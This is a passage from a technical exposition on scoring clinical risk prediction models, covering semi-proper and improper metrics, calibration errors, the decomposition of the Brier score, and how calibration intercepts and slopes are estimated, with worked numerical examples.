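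Other measures based on labels have the same defect with a different optimal threshold. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity (the share of people with the event who are labelled high risk) and specificity (the share of people without it who are labelled low risk). For someone with true risk q, a high-risk label adds to sensitivity in proportion to q divided by the prevalence, and a low-risk label adds to specificity in proportion to 1 − q divided by one minus the prevalence. The high-risk label adds more when q exceeds the prevalence. Therefore, balanced accuracy and the Youden index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) are semi-proper only if the decision threshold equals the prevalence.

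F1 combines sensitivity with the positive predictive value, the share of high-risk people who have the event. In counts,

F1 = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of true positives, FP of false positives and FN of false negatives. The denominator equals the number of people with the event plus the number labelled high risk. Adding one more person with true risk q to the high-risk group therefore raises the numerator by 2q on average and the denominator by 1, which improves F1 only if q is more than half its current value. The best threshold for F1 is half of the best F1 the model can reach. In the simulation that is about 0.28, so at a threshold of 0.1 the true model labels far too many people as high risk for F1's purposes. Five altered models score higher.

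Van Calster and colleagues also call F1 semi-proper when the threshold equals the prevalence. That fits their simulation, where 0.28 is close to the prevalence of 0.304, but it isn't true in general. Suppose 800 people have a true risk of 0, 100 have a risk of 0.2 and 100 have a risk of 0.9, so the prevalence is 0.11. At a threshold of 0.11, the true risks classify the last two groups as high risk, giving 110 true positives, 90 false positives and an F1 of 220/310 ≈ 0.71. A model that understates the middle group's risk as 0.05 has 90 true positives, 10 false positives and 20 false negatives, so its F1 is higher, at 180/210 ≈ 0.86.

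At all three thresholds in the simulation (0.1, 0.304 and 0.5), some altered model beat the true one on kappa (accuracy relative to what chance would produce), the Matthews correlation coefficient (the correlation between labels and outcomes) and the diagnostic odds ratio. Sensitivity or specificity alone is even easier to inflate. For example, a model that gives everybody a risk of 1 has a sensitivity of 1.

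### Measures that reward exaggeration

The discrimination slope, which requires no threshold, is the average predicted risk among people with the event minus the average among people without it. A larger difference suggests better discrimination. In the invented data set, the 270 people with the event have an average predicted risk of 101/270 ≈ 0.374 and the 730 without it have 159/730 ≈ 0.218, so the slope is 0.156. Correcting the predicted risks of 0.3 and 0.6 to the observed proportions, 0.4 and 0.5, changes the averages to 103/270 ≈ 0.381 and 167/730 ≈ 0.229, which worsens the slope to 0.153.

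In a large sample, the predicted risk p of a person with true risk q contributes to the slope in proportion to

p × (q − prevalence).

Like absolute error, this is linear in p, so the best prediction is always 1 if the true risk is above the prevalence and 0 if it is below. That is why the model that pushes risks away from the prevalence of 0.304 has by far the highest discrimination slope in the simulation, 0.320 compared with 0.163 for the true model.

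For mean absolute error, the dividing line is 0.5 instead. The model that moves predicted risks away from 0.5 has the lowest error, 0.282, compared with 0.354 for the true model.

An improper measure can still improve when a model's predictions get better. When recalibration made ADNEX's risks more accurate, its discrimination slope rose from 0.509 to 0.525 and its mean absolute error fell from 0.243 to 0.237. But a reader who sees only the improved slope can't tell whether a model's risks have become more accurate or just more extreme.

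To test whether a new blood marker improves an existing model, researchers often use two related measures that Michael Pencina and colleagues proposed in 2008. One, the integrated discrimination improvement, equals the new model's discrimination slope minus the old model's, so it has the same flaw as the slope. *Improving the Estimation of Prediction Increment Measures in Logistic and Survival Analysis* describes it as a joint measure of the gains in sensitivity and specificity over all cut-offs. But sensitivity averaged over all cut-offs equals the mean predicted risk of people with the event, and exaggerated predictions can raise that mean.

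The net reclassification improvement measures whether people's predicted risks move in the right direction. For people with the event, it subtracts the share whose risk falls from the share whose risk rises. For people without the event, it does the reverse. The measure is the sum of these two differences, with a maximum of 2. The original version counts only moves between risk categories, such as from low to high risk, while the continuous version counts every change, however small.

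The continuous version can be large even when the new model is worse. Suppose the three groups in the invented data have true risks of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, and a new model predicts 0.09, 0.41 and 0.51. Among the 270 people with the event, predictions rise for 220 and fall for 50, a net share of 0.63. Among the 730 without it, predictions fall for 450 and rise for 280, a net share of 0.23. The net reclassification improvement is 0.86, although the new model contains no new information and all its predicted risks are wrong. The expected Brier score worsens by 0.0001.

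With two risk categories, the net reclassification improvement is the difference between the two models' Youden indices. In the simulation, the Youden index at a threshold of 0.1 is 0.135 for the true model and 0.359 for the model that pushes risks away from 0.304. Replacing the true risks with the distorted ones would thus count as an improvement of 0.224.

Hilden and Gerds (2014) advise against relying on the integrated discrimination improvement and the net reclassification improvement (NRI). The NRI also has statistical problems. According to *A confidence ellipse for the Net Reclassification Improvement*, Pepe and colleagues pointed out that it had no valid methods of statistical inference, and Pencina acknowledged that even values below 0.01 can be statistically significant.

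### Why ranking by true risk gives the best AUROC

AUROC depends only on the order of the predicted risks, so it can be proper only if ordering people by their true risks gives the highest expected AUROC. The Neyman–Pearson lemma from hypothesis testing shows that it does.

Imagine choosing whom to label as high risk while allowing a fixed share of false positives, say 10% of the people without the event. The aim is to include as many people with the event as possible. The lemma says to start with the characteristics that are most over-represented among people with the event, meaning those with the highest ratio

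(frequency among people with the event) / (frequency among people without it),

and to work downwards until the 10% is used up. Bayes' theorem links this ratio to the true risk: the odds q/(1 − q) equal the ratio multiplied by the odds of the prevalence. The multiplier is the same for everybody, so ordering people by the ratio and ordering them by true risk come to the same thing. At every false positive rate, then, no model with the same inputs finds more of the people with the event than the true risks do. Their ROC curve is nowhere below another model's, and the area under it is the largest possible.

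Any set of predictions that ranks people in the same order as the true risks also achieves this best value. In the simulation, eight of the ten altered models have exactly the true model's AUROC of 0.746, including the one with a Brier score of 0.442. Only the random changes and the wrong coefficient reorder people, reducing AUROC to 0.737 and 0.733. The partial AUROC, which uses only part of the curve, and the area under the precision–recall curve, which plots positive predictive value against sensitivity, are semi-proper for the same reason.

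This argument applies to a whole population. In a sample, the number of pairs that AUROC averages over depends on how many people have the event. Byrne proves that the true order still has the highest expected AUROC if the outcomes are independent or the number of events is fixed in advance. If neither condition holds, another order can have a higher expected AUROC.

One of Byrne's counterexamples has four people and three possible outcomes. With probability 1/2 the first two people have the event, with probability 7/16 only the third does, and with probability 1/16 only the fourth does. The true risks are therefore 1/2, 1/2, 7/16 and 1/16. Ranking by true risk gives an AUROC of 1 in the first case, 1/3 in the second and 0 in the third, for an expected value of 31/48. Ranking the third person first lowers the AUROC to 1/2 in the first case but raises it to 1 in the second, for an expected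 value of 33/48. The wrong order has the higher expected AUROC because when the third person has the event, no one else does, so that person's rank alone determines the AUROC.

Byrne acknowledges that such dependence is extreme. Independence is usually a fair assumption for patients recruited separately, but less so for infections on a single hospital ward, where one patient's outcome changes another's risk.

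The scaled Brier score also gets a weaker rating because it divides by a quantity that depends on the outcomes. Take two people with true risks of 0.25 and 0.75. The scaled score is defined only if exactly one of them has the event, and in nine out of ten such cases that is the second person (probability 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625, against 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625 for the first). The predictions with the best expected scaled score are therefore 0.1 and 0.9 rather than the true risks. The gain from distorting predictions in this way shrinks in larger samples, where the observed prevalence varies little from one sample to the next.

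### Can a calibration error identify the true risks?

ECE divides people into groups by predicted risk, takes the absolute gap between the average prediction and the observed proportion in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. ICI does the same with a smoothed curve instead of groups, and ECI squares the gaps. In the simulation, the true model does best on all three measures, with an average ECE of 0.033, ICI of 0.021 and ECI of 0.023. The next best, the model with random changes, has 0.036, 0.025 and 0.028.

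However, the ten altered models do not include one that gives everybody the prevalence. Such a model is moderately calibrated, so its ECE and ICI in the whole population are zero, the same as for the true risks. ECE and ICI are therefore not strictly proper.

A less crude model can also tie with the true risks. Suppose the true risks of the three groups in the invented data are again 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, but a model can't distinguish the last two groups and gives both their average risk of 0.44. All its predictions match the observed proportions, so ECE, ICI and ECI are zero in the population. This example is needed for ECI because Van Calster and colleagues divide it by its value for a model without discrimination, which gives zero divided by zero for a constant prediction equal to the prevalence. The Brier score is better for the true risks (0.1670) than for the merged ones (0.1682). By the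 definition that Van Calster and colleagues use, the three calibration measures are therefore at best semi-proper.

In a finite sample, the true risks can have a higher ECE than other predictions. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025) prove in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* that replacing every prediction with the average prediction never increases ECE, whatever the outcomes are. With a constant prediction, ECE is the absolute gap between the average prediction and the overall event proportion. Before taking the absolute value, that gap is the weighted average of the group gaps, where positive and negative gaps can cancel. The ECE of the original predictions takes absolute values before averaging, so its gaps can't cancel. In the invented data, the model's ECE is 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.05, and giving everyone the average prediction of 0.26 reduces it to 0.01.

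Hartline and colleagues illustrate the problem with the same two people, whose true risks are 0.25 and 0.75. If each distinct prediction forms its own group, predicting the true risks gives an ECE of 0.25 when only the second person has the event, 0.75 when only the first does, and 0.5 otherwise, for an expected value of 0.375. Predicting 0.5 for both gives an ECE of 0 when exactly one of them has the event and 0.5 otherwise, for an expected value of 0.1875.

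Larger samples reduce the ECE penalty for predicting the true risks but do not remove it. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains that with n people in m groups, predicting the true risks gives an ECE of around √(m/n) by chance alone, while a constant prediction keeps everyone in one group and gives around √(1/n). In the setting of the simulation above, predicting 0.304 for all 1,000 people would give an average ECE of about 0.012, well below the true model's 0.033. This ranking depends on how the software handles ties. The 0.012 assumes that people with the same predicted risk stay together. If the software split them at random into ten equal groups, the constant model's ECE would be about 0.037, slightly worse than the true model's.

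A small change to the formula makes a grouped calibration error proper. The modified error sums the differences between predicted risks and outcomes within each group, squares each group's total, adds the squares and divides by n². Hartline and colleagues show that its expected value has two parts. The first is the same formula with true risks in place of outcomes, which is zero when the predictions equal the true risks. The second is the sum of q(1 − q) over all people, divided by n², where q is a person's true risk. The second part does not depend on the predictions or groups, so replacing the true risks with other predictions cannot reduce the expected error.

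Lu and colleagues tested the idea on neural networks that classify images. When they increased the number of groups from 5 to 2,000, the relationship between a network's calibration and its predictive quality reversed with the usual calibration error but stayed much the same with the corrected versions.

Even the corrected measure cannot identify the true risks in a large sample. For a calibrated model, the expected value of one version is the Brier score divided by n, so this version favours the true risks over a constant prediction by an amount that shrinks towards zero as the sample grows. Any measure designed to approach zero for every calibrated model has this limitation, because a model that predicts the prevalence for everybody is calibrated.

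## How does one overall score reflect both calibration and discrimination?

Unlike a calibration error, the Brier score and log loss get worse with any kind of error, so a developer cannot tell from a score such as 0.172 what to fix. The predicted risks may be too high or too low, which a simple correction can fix. Or the model may fail to distinguish higher-risk from lower-risk patients, which calls for better predictors or a better use of them. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy published a decomposition of the Brier score that measures these two problems separately.

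### Murphy's decomposition

Suppose a proportion o of the people with predicted risk p have the event. This group's average Brier score is (p − o)² + o(1 − o), by the same algebra as for the expected Brier score. The invented data set has three such groups.

| Predicted risk p | Observed proportion o | Share of people | (p − o)² | o(1 − o) | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
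| 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

Murphy's *reliability* is the average of (p − o)² over everyone in the sample, here 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.005. The name is confusing because lower values are better, with 0 the best possible.

The average of o(1 − o) is 0.167. To see what it contains, write ō for the overall event proportion. The average of o is ō, so

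average of o(1 − o) = ō − average of o²,
average of (o − ō)² = average of o² − ō².

Adding the two lines and rearranging gives

average of o(1 − o) = ō(1 − ō) − average of (o − ō)².

Murphy called ō(1 − ō) the *uncertainty*. It depends only on how common the event is, and here it equals 0.27 × 0.73 = 0.1971. The average of (o − ō)² is the *resolution*, which measures how far the groups' event proportions lie from the overall proportion. Here it is 0.5 × 0.17² + 0.3 × 0.13² + 0.2 × 0.23² = 0.0301. Resolution captures discrimination, and it has a minus sign because more of it improves the score:

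Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty = 0.0050 − 0.0301 + 0.1971 = 0.1720.

The direct calculation agrees. The squared errors in the three groups add up to 45, 75 and 52, and 172 / 1,000 = 0.172.

Most of this model's Brier score therefore comes from uncertainty that its predictions do not resolve. Correcting its predicted risks could lower the score by only 0.005. Dividing every predicted risk by ten would leave the resolution and the AUROC unchanged, but it would raise the reliability term to 0.0838 and the Brier score to 0.2508.

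### The same split for other proper scores

Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, extended the decomposition to strictly proper scores for outcomes with any finite number of possible values. For a yes-or-no outcome, it uses the calibration function g(p):

expected score = average of d(p, g(p)) + average of H(g(p)).

The divergence d(p, g(p)) is the extra expected penalty for predicting p when the event proportion is g(p). It is (p − g(p))² for the Brier score and the Kullback–Leibler divergence for log loss. Each proper rule derives from a concave function H, and H(g(p)) is the expected penalty for predicting g(p) instead. The average of H(g(p)) is the *refinement* term, the score the model would get after perfect recalibration. For the Brier score, refinement equals uncertainty minus resolution.

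In the invented data, the model's log loss is 0.514, the sum of a divergence of 0.011 and a refinement of 0.503. Predicting 0.27 for everyone gives a log loss of 0.583. Subtracting the refinement from this gives the model's resolution, 0.080.

A strictly increasing change to the predicted risks changes the divergence but not the refinement, because it neither merges nor splits groups. Plaud and colleagues apply this to temperature scaling, a common way to recalibrate neural networks that multiplies every logit by the same number. Any improvement it makes in expected log loss comes from better calibration.

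This fact also explains the results of the simulation with ten altered versions of a true model. Eight of them have the same AUROC as the true model and the same refinement, 0.177, so the rest of their Brier score is miscalibration. Miscalibration is 0.023 for the model that adds 0.75 to every logit and 0.265 for the one that pushes risks on either side of 0.1 further apart. The other two models also lose some refinement.

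### What recalibration cannot repair

Refinement itself has two sources. Some uncertainty would remain even if every predicted risk were the true risk. The rest arises because the model gives the same predicted risk to people whose true risks differ, and this part is the *grouping loss*. For the Brier score, the full expression is

expected score = average of (p − g(p))² + average of (g(p) − q)² + average of q(1 − q),

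or calibration loss plus grouping loss plus irreducible loss.

Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, give an example in which half the population has a true risk of 0.9, the other half has 0.1, and the model predicts 0.5 for everybody. The calibration loss is 0, the grouping loss is 0.4² = 0.16 and the irreducible loss is 0.09. Recalibration cannot reduce the 0.16, because it gives everyone with the same predicted risk the same new one. The irreducible loss is fixed only for a given set of inputs, so adding an informative blood test would lower it.

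A Brier score cannot show how much grouping loss a model has. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) point out in *Beyond calibration* that a score of 0.15 could belong to a model that predicts the true risks or to a poor model of an almost fully predictable outcome. Measuring the grouping loss directly would require knowing the true risks, but the paper gives a way to estimate a lower bound.

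Grouping loss can be detected by looking for differences in event proportions among people with similar predicted risks. Suppose 70% of the people with a predicted risk of 0.7 have the event, so the model appears calibrated at this level. If their characteristics divide them into two halves with event proportions of 60% and 80%, the true risks must vary by at least that much, and the grouping loss at this level is at least 0.1² = 0.01. Perez-Lebel and colleagues sort the predictions into bins and use a decision tree on half of the data in each bin to find groups with different event proportions. They then measure the event proportions of these groups in the other half, so that chance patterns found by the tree don't inflate the estimate.

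One correction subtracts the differences between regions that chance alone would produce. Another accounts for the slightly different predicted risks within a bin, which would otherwise count as grouping loss. In simulations with known true risks, the corrected estimate came close to the actual grouping loss when the regions were small enough, while the uncorrected estimate was much too high. The corrected estimate is still a lower bound on the grouping loss because true risks can also vary within a region.

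Perez-Lebel and colleagues applied the method to 15 image classifiers trained on ordinary photographs. Most had substantial grouping loss on a test set of paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions, and recalibration did not remove it. The classifiers had little or none on ordinary photographs. A language model that classified questions by topic also had grouping loss on topics absent from its training, with no evidence of any on familiar ones. These are not medical models, but the results suggest that a model used on a new kind of patient may need more than recalibration.

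*Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) proves that recalibrating separately within regions of the input space gives calibrated predictions whose grouping loss is no higher than before. The grouping loss falls by the average variance of the new predictions among people who had the same original prediction. In Charpentier and Fernandes Machado's example, recalibrating the two halves separately would give predictions of 0.9 and 0.1 and remove the entire grouping loss of 0.16. This works because the method uses the model's inputs again, so in effect it builds a new model. Each region needs enough people with known outcomes.

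### Estimating the terms by recalibrating

Siegert shows in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* that Murphy's terms are differences between the scores of the original predictions, the recalibrated predictions, and a reference prediction, which usually assigns everyone the prevalence.

| Predictions for the invented data | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) | 0.1720 | 0.514 |
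| Recalibrated (0.1, 0.4, 0.5) | 0.1670 | 0.503 |
| Prevalence for everyone (0.27) | 0.1971 | 0.583 |

Miscalibration is the original score minus the recalibrated score, which is 0.0050 for the Brier score. Discrimination is the prevalence score minus the recalibrated score, which is 0.0301. Uncertainty is the prevalence score itself. By these definitions, the original score exactly equals miscalibration minus discrimination plus uncertainty for any scoring rule.

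Recalibrating by replacing each prediction with its observed proportion works when there are only three distinct predictions. With continuous predictors, however, almost everyone has a different predicted risk, and this method replaces each prediction with that person's own outcome. The recalibrated Brier score is then 0, so the entire original score counts as miscalibration and the model seems to discriminate perfectly.

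*Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* avoids this with isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting risks that never fall as the predicted risk rises. With this method, miscalibration and discrimination cannot be negative under any proper score. For the Brier score, they equal Murphy's terms if the observed proportions rise with the predicted risk, as they do in the invented data. The paper applies the method to four sets of rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, covering 86 days in 2016.

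| Forecast | Brier score | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European weather centre's ensemble | 0.266 | 0.066 | 0.044 | 0.244 |
| Climate-based reference | 0.234 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.244 |
| Statistically corrected ensemble | 0.232 | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.244 |
| Logistic model | 0.206 | 0.017 | 0.056 | 0.244 |

The ensemble came from a world-leading forecasting system, but it scored worse than a constant forecast of the rain frequency. Its discrimination was second best, though, and recalibration would have lowered its score to 0.200, better than the climate-based forecast and the corrected ensemble. That score is probably somewhat optimistic, because the recalibration used the same 86 days as the scoring.

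For ADNEX, logistic recalibration lowered the Brier score from 0.133 to 0.118, so the miscalibration is about 0.015. The uncertainty is 0.250, so the discrimination is about 0.250 − 0.118 = 0.132. Logistic recalibration can only shift and rescale the logits, so some miscalibration may remain in the 0.118.

The choice of reference can affect the discrimination term as much as the recalibration does. Siegert scored forecasts of average summer temperature in Europe, which had been rising for years. The discrimination term was 0.079 against the long-run distribution of temperatures but only 0.043 against a forecast based on the previous summer. A medical model's discrimination term could also shrink if the reference were an existing model that uses only age.

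The miscalibration term alone can mislead. Resin (2026), in *Calibration in Context*, re-examined a recalibration method that an earlier comparison of image classifiers had ranked best by a calibration error. The method sorts the predictions for each image category into bins and replaces each with the observed proportion in its bin. Averaged over seven networks on a standard ten-category image set, it cut miscalibration from 0.063 to 0.009 (all scores are multiplied by 100). But discrimination fell from 8.28 to 7.18, so the Brier score rose from 0.78 to 1.83, and the share of images classified correctly fell from 95% to 89%. Isotonic regression with some smoothing reduced miscalibration to about 0.05, preserved discrimination and lowered the Brier score to 0.76.

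Ferrer and Ramos conclude from this kind of trade-off that calibration measures should not be used to judge a finished system. In their view, the system with the better expected score has the better probabilities, and miscalibration matters only to developers who can still fix it. This rule is sound for choosing between two models that nobody will change, provided the chosen score penalises the errors that matter. It is less useful to a hospital that is considering someone else's model and can recalibrate it, because overall scores alone would rank a model like the Niamey ensemble last.

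### Why binned terms are biased and do not add up

Many analysts estimate Murphy's terms by sorting predictions into bins, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2, and treating everyone in a bin as having the bin's average predicted risk. The terms then describe these averaged predictions rather than the model's original predictions.

The effect appears in the invented data if the people with predicted risks of 0.3 and 0.6 go into one bin. That bin has 500 people, an average predicted risk of 0.42 and an observed proportion of 0.44. Reliability shrinks to 0.5 × 0.02² = 0.0002, because an underestimate in one group and an overestimate in the other nearly cancel, and resolution becomes 0.0289. Reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty is then 0.0002 − 0.0289 + 0.1971 = 0.1684, which is 0.0036 less than the Brier score.

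Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe, in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, identified the missing amount as the variance of the predicted risks within bins minus twice their covariance with the outcomes. In the example, this is 0.0108 − 0.0072 = 0.0036. The sum can also be too high. In 4,928 forecasts of whether the tropical Pacific would be warmer than normal, it exceeded the Brier score of 0.19 by up to 25% when there were few bins. Components defined as score differences always add up to the overall score, but if they are calculated with bins, they still depend on the bin boundaries.

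Narrow bins reduce this problem but, as with ECE, increase the miscalibration that appears by chance. If all the invented model's predictions were correct, the expected reliability with the three original groups would be (0.09 + 0.21 + 0.24) / 1,000 ≈ 0.0005 instead of 0. With 100 groups of ten people each, it would be about 0.016, three times the model's actual miscalibration. Chance differences between groups also inflate the resolution. Ferro and Fricker (2012), in *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score*, propose a correction that reduces the bias but doesn't remove it completely.

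### Reading a Brier score

Whether a Brier score is good depends on the prevalence. A model that predicts the prevalence for everyone has neither miscalibration nor resolution, so its score is prevalence × (1 − prevalence). That is 0.25 at a prevalence of 50%, 0.09 at 10% and 0.0099 at 1%. A score of 0.05 would therefore be excellent at a prevalence of 50% but very poor at 1%.

The scaled Brier score takes this into account:

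scaled Brier score = 1 − Brier score / (prevalence × (1 − prevalence)).

The scaled Brier score is 0 for a model that gives everyone the prevalence, 1 for one that predicts every outcome correctly and with certainty, and negative for one that does worse than the prevalence. The invented model's score is 1 − 0.172 / 0.1971 ≈ 0.13. ADNEX's is about 0.47, or 0.53 after recalibration.

Comparing Brier scores from different populations can mislead even when the model is the same. Prati and Johari split the score into the average squared error among people with the event and the average among people without it. Neither average depends on prevalence if the predicted risks within each group keep the same distribution. In the invented data, the averages are 0.427 and 0.078. If the event were half as common, at 13.5%, and nothing else about the two groups changed, the Brier score would improve to 0.135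 × 0.427 + 0.865 × 0.078 ≈ 0.125 and the AUROC would stay at 0.731. But the predicted risks would be much too high, miscalibration would rise from 0.005 to 0.019, and the scaled Brier score would drop to −0.07.

Scaling does not make scores comparable across populations either, because they depend on the spread of true risks as well as the average. Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, simulated two populations with a prevalence of 50%. In one, the true risks were spread evenly between 0 and 1, and predictions with random errors of up to 0.2 had a median Brier score of 0.179. In the other, the true risks clustered around 0.5, and predictions that matched them exactly scored 0.200. The scaled scores, about 0.28 and 0.20, also favour the worse predictions.

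A model that predicts every true risk exactly still has a Brier score above 0. When the true risks were spread evenly between 0 and 1, such a model's median score was 0.167. Hoessly treats an observed score of 0 as a sign of overfitting or some other mistake.

Scoring about the same as predicting the prevalence for everyone doesn't prove that a model is useless. Hoessly based one simulation on survey data in which 7% of people had osteoporosis, so predicting the prevalence would score about 0.065. The true risks scored 0.054, so even a perfect model would improve the score by only about 0.011. In a sample of only 300 people, chance can even make the true risks score worse than the observed prevalence. This happened in about 6% of simulated samples when the true risks ranged from 0 to 0.2.

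A model can have a low Brier score and still be poorly calibrated. Adding 0.1 to every osteoporosis risk raised the score only from 0.054 to 0.064, although it made the average predicted risk more than twice the prevalence. The score also does not depend on whether the errors go in the same direction. With true risks spread evenly between 0 and 1, Hoessly added 0.1 to every prediction in one set and randomly added or subtracted 0.1 in another. Both sets had a median Brier score of 0.176, but the average predicted risk was about 0.095 too high in the set with the constant error and correct in the other.

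## How are calibration-in-the-large and the calibration slope estimated?

Hoessly's two sets of predictions had the same Brier score but different calibration-in-the-large. The calibration slope shows whether predictions are too spread out or too close together.

### Observed and expected events

The O:E ratio divides the observed number of events by the sum of the predicted risks, which is the number of events expected if the predictions are right on average. In the invented data, the predicted risks add up to 500 × 0.1 + 300 × 0.3 + 200 × 0.6 = 260, and 270 people had the event, so the ratio is 270/260 ≈ 1.04. A ratio above 1 means that the predictions are too low on average. In the ADNEX validation, 434 women had a malignant tumour and the predicted risks add up to about 353, which gives a ratio of 1.23.

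Some papers report the inverse, E:O, where a value above 1 means predictions are too high. Others use a difference. *Meta-analysis of prediction model performance across multiple studies*, for example, defines calibration-in-the-large as the gap between the mean prediction and the mean outcome.

A confidence interval for the ratio starts from the number of events, O. Given the people in the sample, the predicted risks are fixed and only O varies by chance, with variance equal to the sum of q(1 − q) over everybody. Analysts usually work with the logarithm of the ratio, because a ratio of 2 and a ratio of 1/2 are then equally far from the target. Its standard error is approximately

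SE(log O:E) ≈ √(sum of q(1 − q)) / O.

In the invented data, taking the observed proportions as the true risks gives a sum of 167 and a standard error of √167 / 270 ≈ 0.048. The 95% interval for O:E is 0.95 to 1.14, so chance could easily produce a gap of ten events.

Van Calster and colleagues obtained their interval for ADNEX, 1.17 to 1.29, with a bootstrap. They drew 1,000 samples of 894 women with replacement from the original 894, calculated the ratio in each, and took the range of the middle 95% of the results. The formula gives the same interval to two decimals. The recalibrated model's Brier score of 0.118 is a fair estimate of the average q(1 − q), so the variance of O is about 894 × 0.118 ≈ 105. A cruder formula, √((1 − prevalence)/O), assumes that all the women have the same risk. It gives 1.15 to 1.31, which is too wide for a model that separates high risks from low ones this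 well.

The O:E ratio is easy to explain, but it can't be used as a correction factor. Multiplying ADNEX's predictions by 1.23 would turn a predicted risk of 90% into 111%.

### Cox's recalibration model

Working on the logit scale avoids impossible probabilities. In 1958 the statistician David Cox proposed checking a set of predicted probabilities by fitting a logistic regression to the outcomes with the linear predictor L, the logit of the predicted risk, as the only input:

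logit P(Y = 1) = a + bL.

If a = 0 and b = 1, the equation returns the predicted risks unchanged. Other values of a shift every logit by the same amount, and other values of b stretch or compress them.

Analysts fit this equation in two ways. To measure calibration-in-the-large, they fix b at 1 and estimate only a, which is the calibration intercept. Statistical software calls a term whose coefficient is fixed at 1 an offset. To measure spread, they estimate a and b together, and b is the calibration slope. The intercept from this joint fit is not the calibration intercept and can have the opposite sign.

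Both fits use maximum likelihood. Write r for a person's fitted risk, the probability whose logit is a + bL, and y for the outcome. The log-likelihood is the sum of y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r), and setting its slopes with respect to a and b to zero gives two equations:

sum of (y − r) = 0,
sum of L(y − r) = 0.

The offset fit has to satisfy only the first, which requires the fitted risks to add up to the observed number of events. The joint fit has to satisfy both, so its errors must also not tend to rise or fall with L. Neither fit has a closed-form solution, so software finds each one by repeated approximation.

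For the invented data, the offset fit gives a = 0.063. This raises the predicted risks of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 to 0.106, 0.313 and 0.615, and the expected number of events to about 53 + 94 + 123 = 270, which satisfies the first equation. The intercept is approximately the observed minus the originally expected number of events, divided by the sum of p(1 − p), which gives 10/156 ≈ 0.064.

| Fit to the invented data | a | b | Log-likelihood |
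|---|---|---|---|
| Original predictions | 0 | 1 | −513.93 |
| b held at 1 | 0.063 | 1 | −513.61 |
| Both estimated | −0.069 | 0.852 | −511.74 |

The standard errors come from the curvature of the log-likelihood:

SE(calibration intercept) = 1 / √(sum of r(1 − r)),
SE(calibration slope) = 1 / √(sum of r(1 − r)(L − m)²),

where r comes from the fit in question and m is the average of L weighted by r(1 − r). In the invented data the sums are about 159 and 176, so the standard errors are 0.079 and 0.075. The 95% intervals are −0.09 to 0.22 for the calibration intercept and 0.70 to 1.00 for the slope. Because the second formula depends on how far the linear predictors lie from their average, a sample in which everybody has a similar predicted risk says little about the slope.

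Likelihood-ratio tests compare the rows of the table. If an extra parameter isn't needed, twice the gain in log-likelihood from adding it roughly follows a chi-square distribution, with a 5% cut-off of 3.84. This statistic is 0.64 for freeing the intercept and 3.74 for then freeing the slope, just short of the cut-off. Testing a = 0 and b = 1 together gives 4.4, below the two-parameter cut-off of 5.99, with a p-value of 0.11. The R package CalibrationCurves reports this joint test as U. In its worked example on CRAN, the calibration intercept is 0.22 (0.00 to 0.44), the slope is 0.82 (0.67 to 0.98) and the joint statistic is 8.43, with a p-value of 0.015.

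A predicted risk of exactly 0 or 1 has an infinite logit, which breaks both fits. The simulation study *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026) therefore clips predictions to between 0.000001 and 0.999999. It also records how many predictions are that close to 0 or 1, because a clipped prediction of 0 has a logit of −13.8, and a few such values can change the slope substantially. Since every patient's true risk is known in the simulation, the study also fits Cox's equation to the true risks instead of the outcomes, which removes the outcome noise.

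### Two intercepts, often confused

In the invented data, the calibration intercept is 0.063, which correctly indicates that predictions are slightly too low on average. The joint fit's intercept is −0.069, which a reader applying the usual rule would wrongly take to mean that they are too high. The joint intercept is the log odds of the event for people whose L is 0, meaning those with a predicted risk of 50%, and the fitted event proportion for them is about 48%. There may be few patients with a predicted risk near 50%.

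Reading the intercept of the joint fit as calibration-in-the-large can hide a large error. In the simulation with altered versions of a true model, one version doubles every logit. The true logit is then half of L, so in a large sample the joint fit gives a = 0 and b = 0.5. Most true risks in this simulation are below 50%, so doubling the logits moves most predicted risks towards 0. The predictions are therefore too low on average, with an O:E ratio of 1.34 and a calibration intercept of 0.63. An analyst who read a = 0 as calibration-in-the-large would wrongly conclude that they are right on average.

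De Cock Campo (2023), in *Towards reliable predictive analytics*, writes the two fits as separate equations and extends them to other outcomes, such as counts. Some other papers do not keep the fits separate. *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization* (2026) fits the joint model and interprets its intercept as a sign of overall over- or underprediction. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) does the same, and it treats a positive intercept as overconfidence. *Machine learning-based clinical prediction modeling* (2020), a guide for clinicians, also links a positive intercept to predictions that are too high. Both have the sign backwards, since a positive intercept is added to the logits, which means the original predictions were too low.

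### What the ADNEX values mean

ADNEX had a calibration intercept of 0.81 (0.62 to 1.01) and a calibration slope of 0.93 (0.83 to 1.05). The standard error formula gives nearly the same interval for the intercept. The sum of r(1 − r) is about 105, so the standard error is 0.097 and the interval is 0.62 to 1.00.

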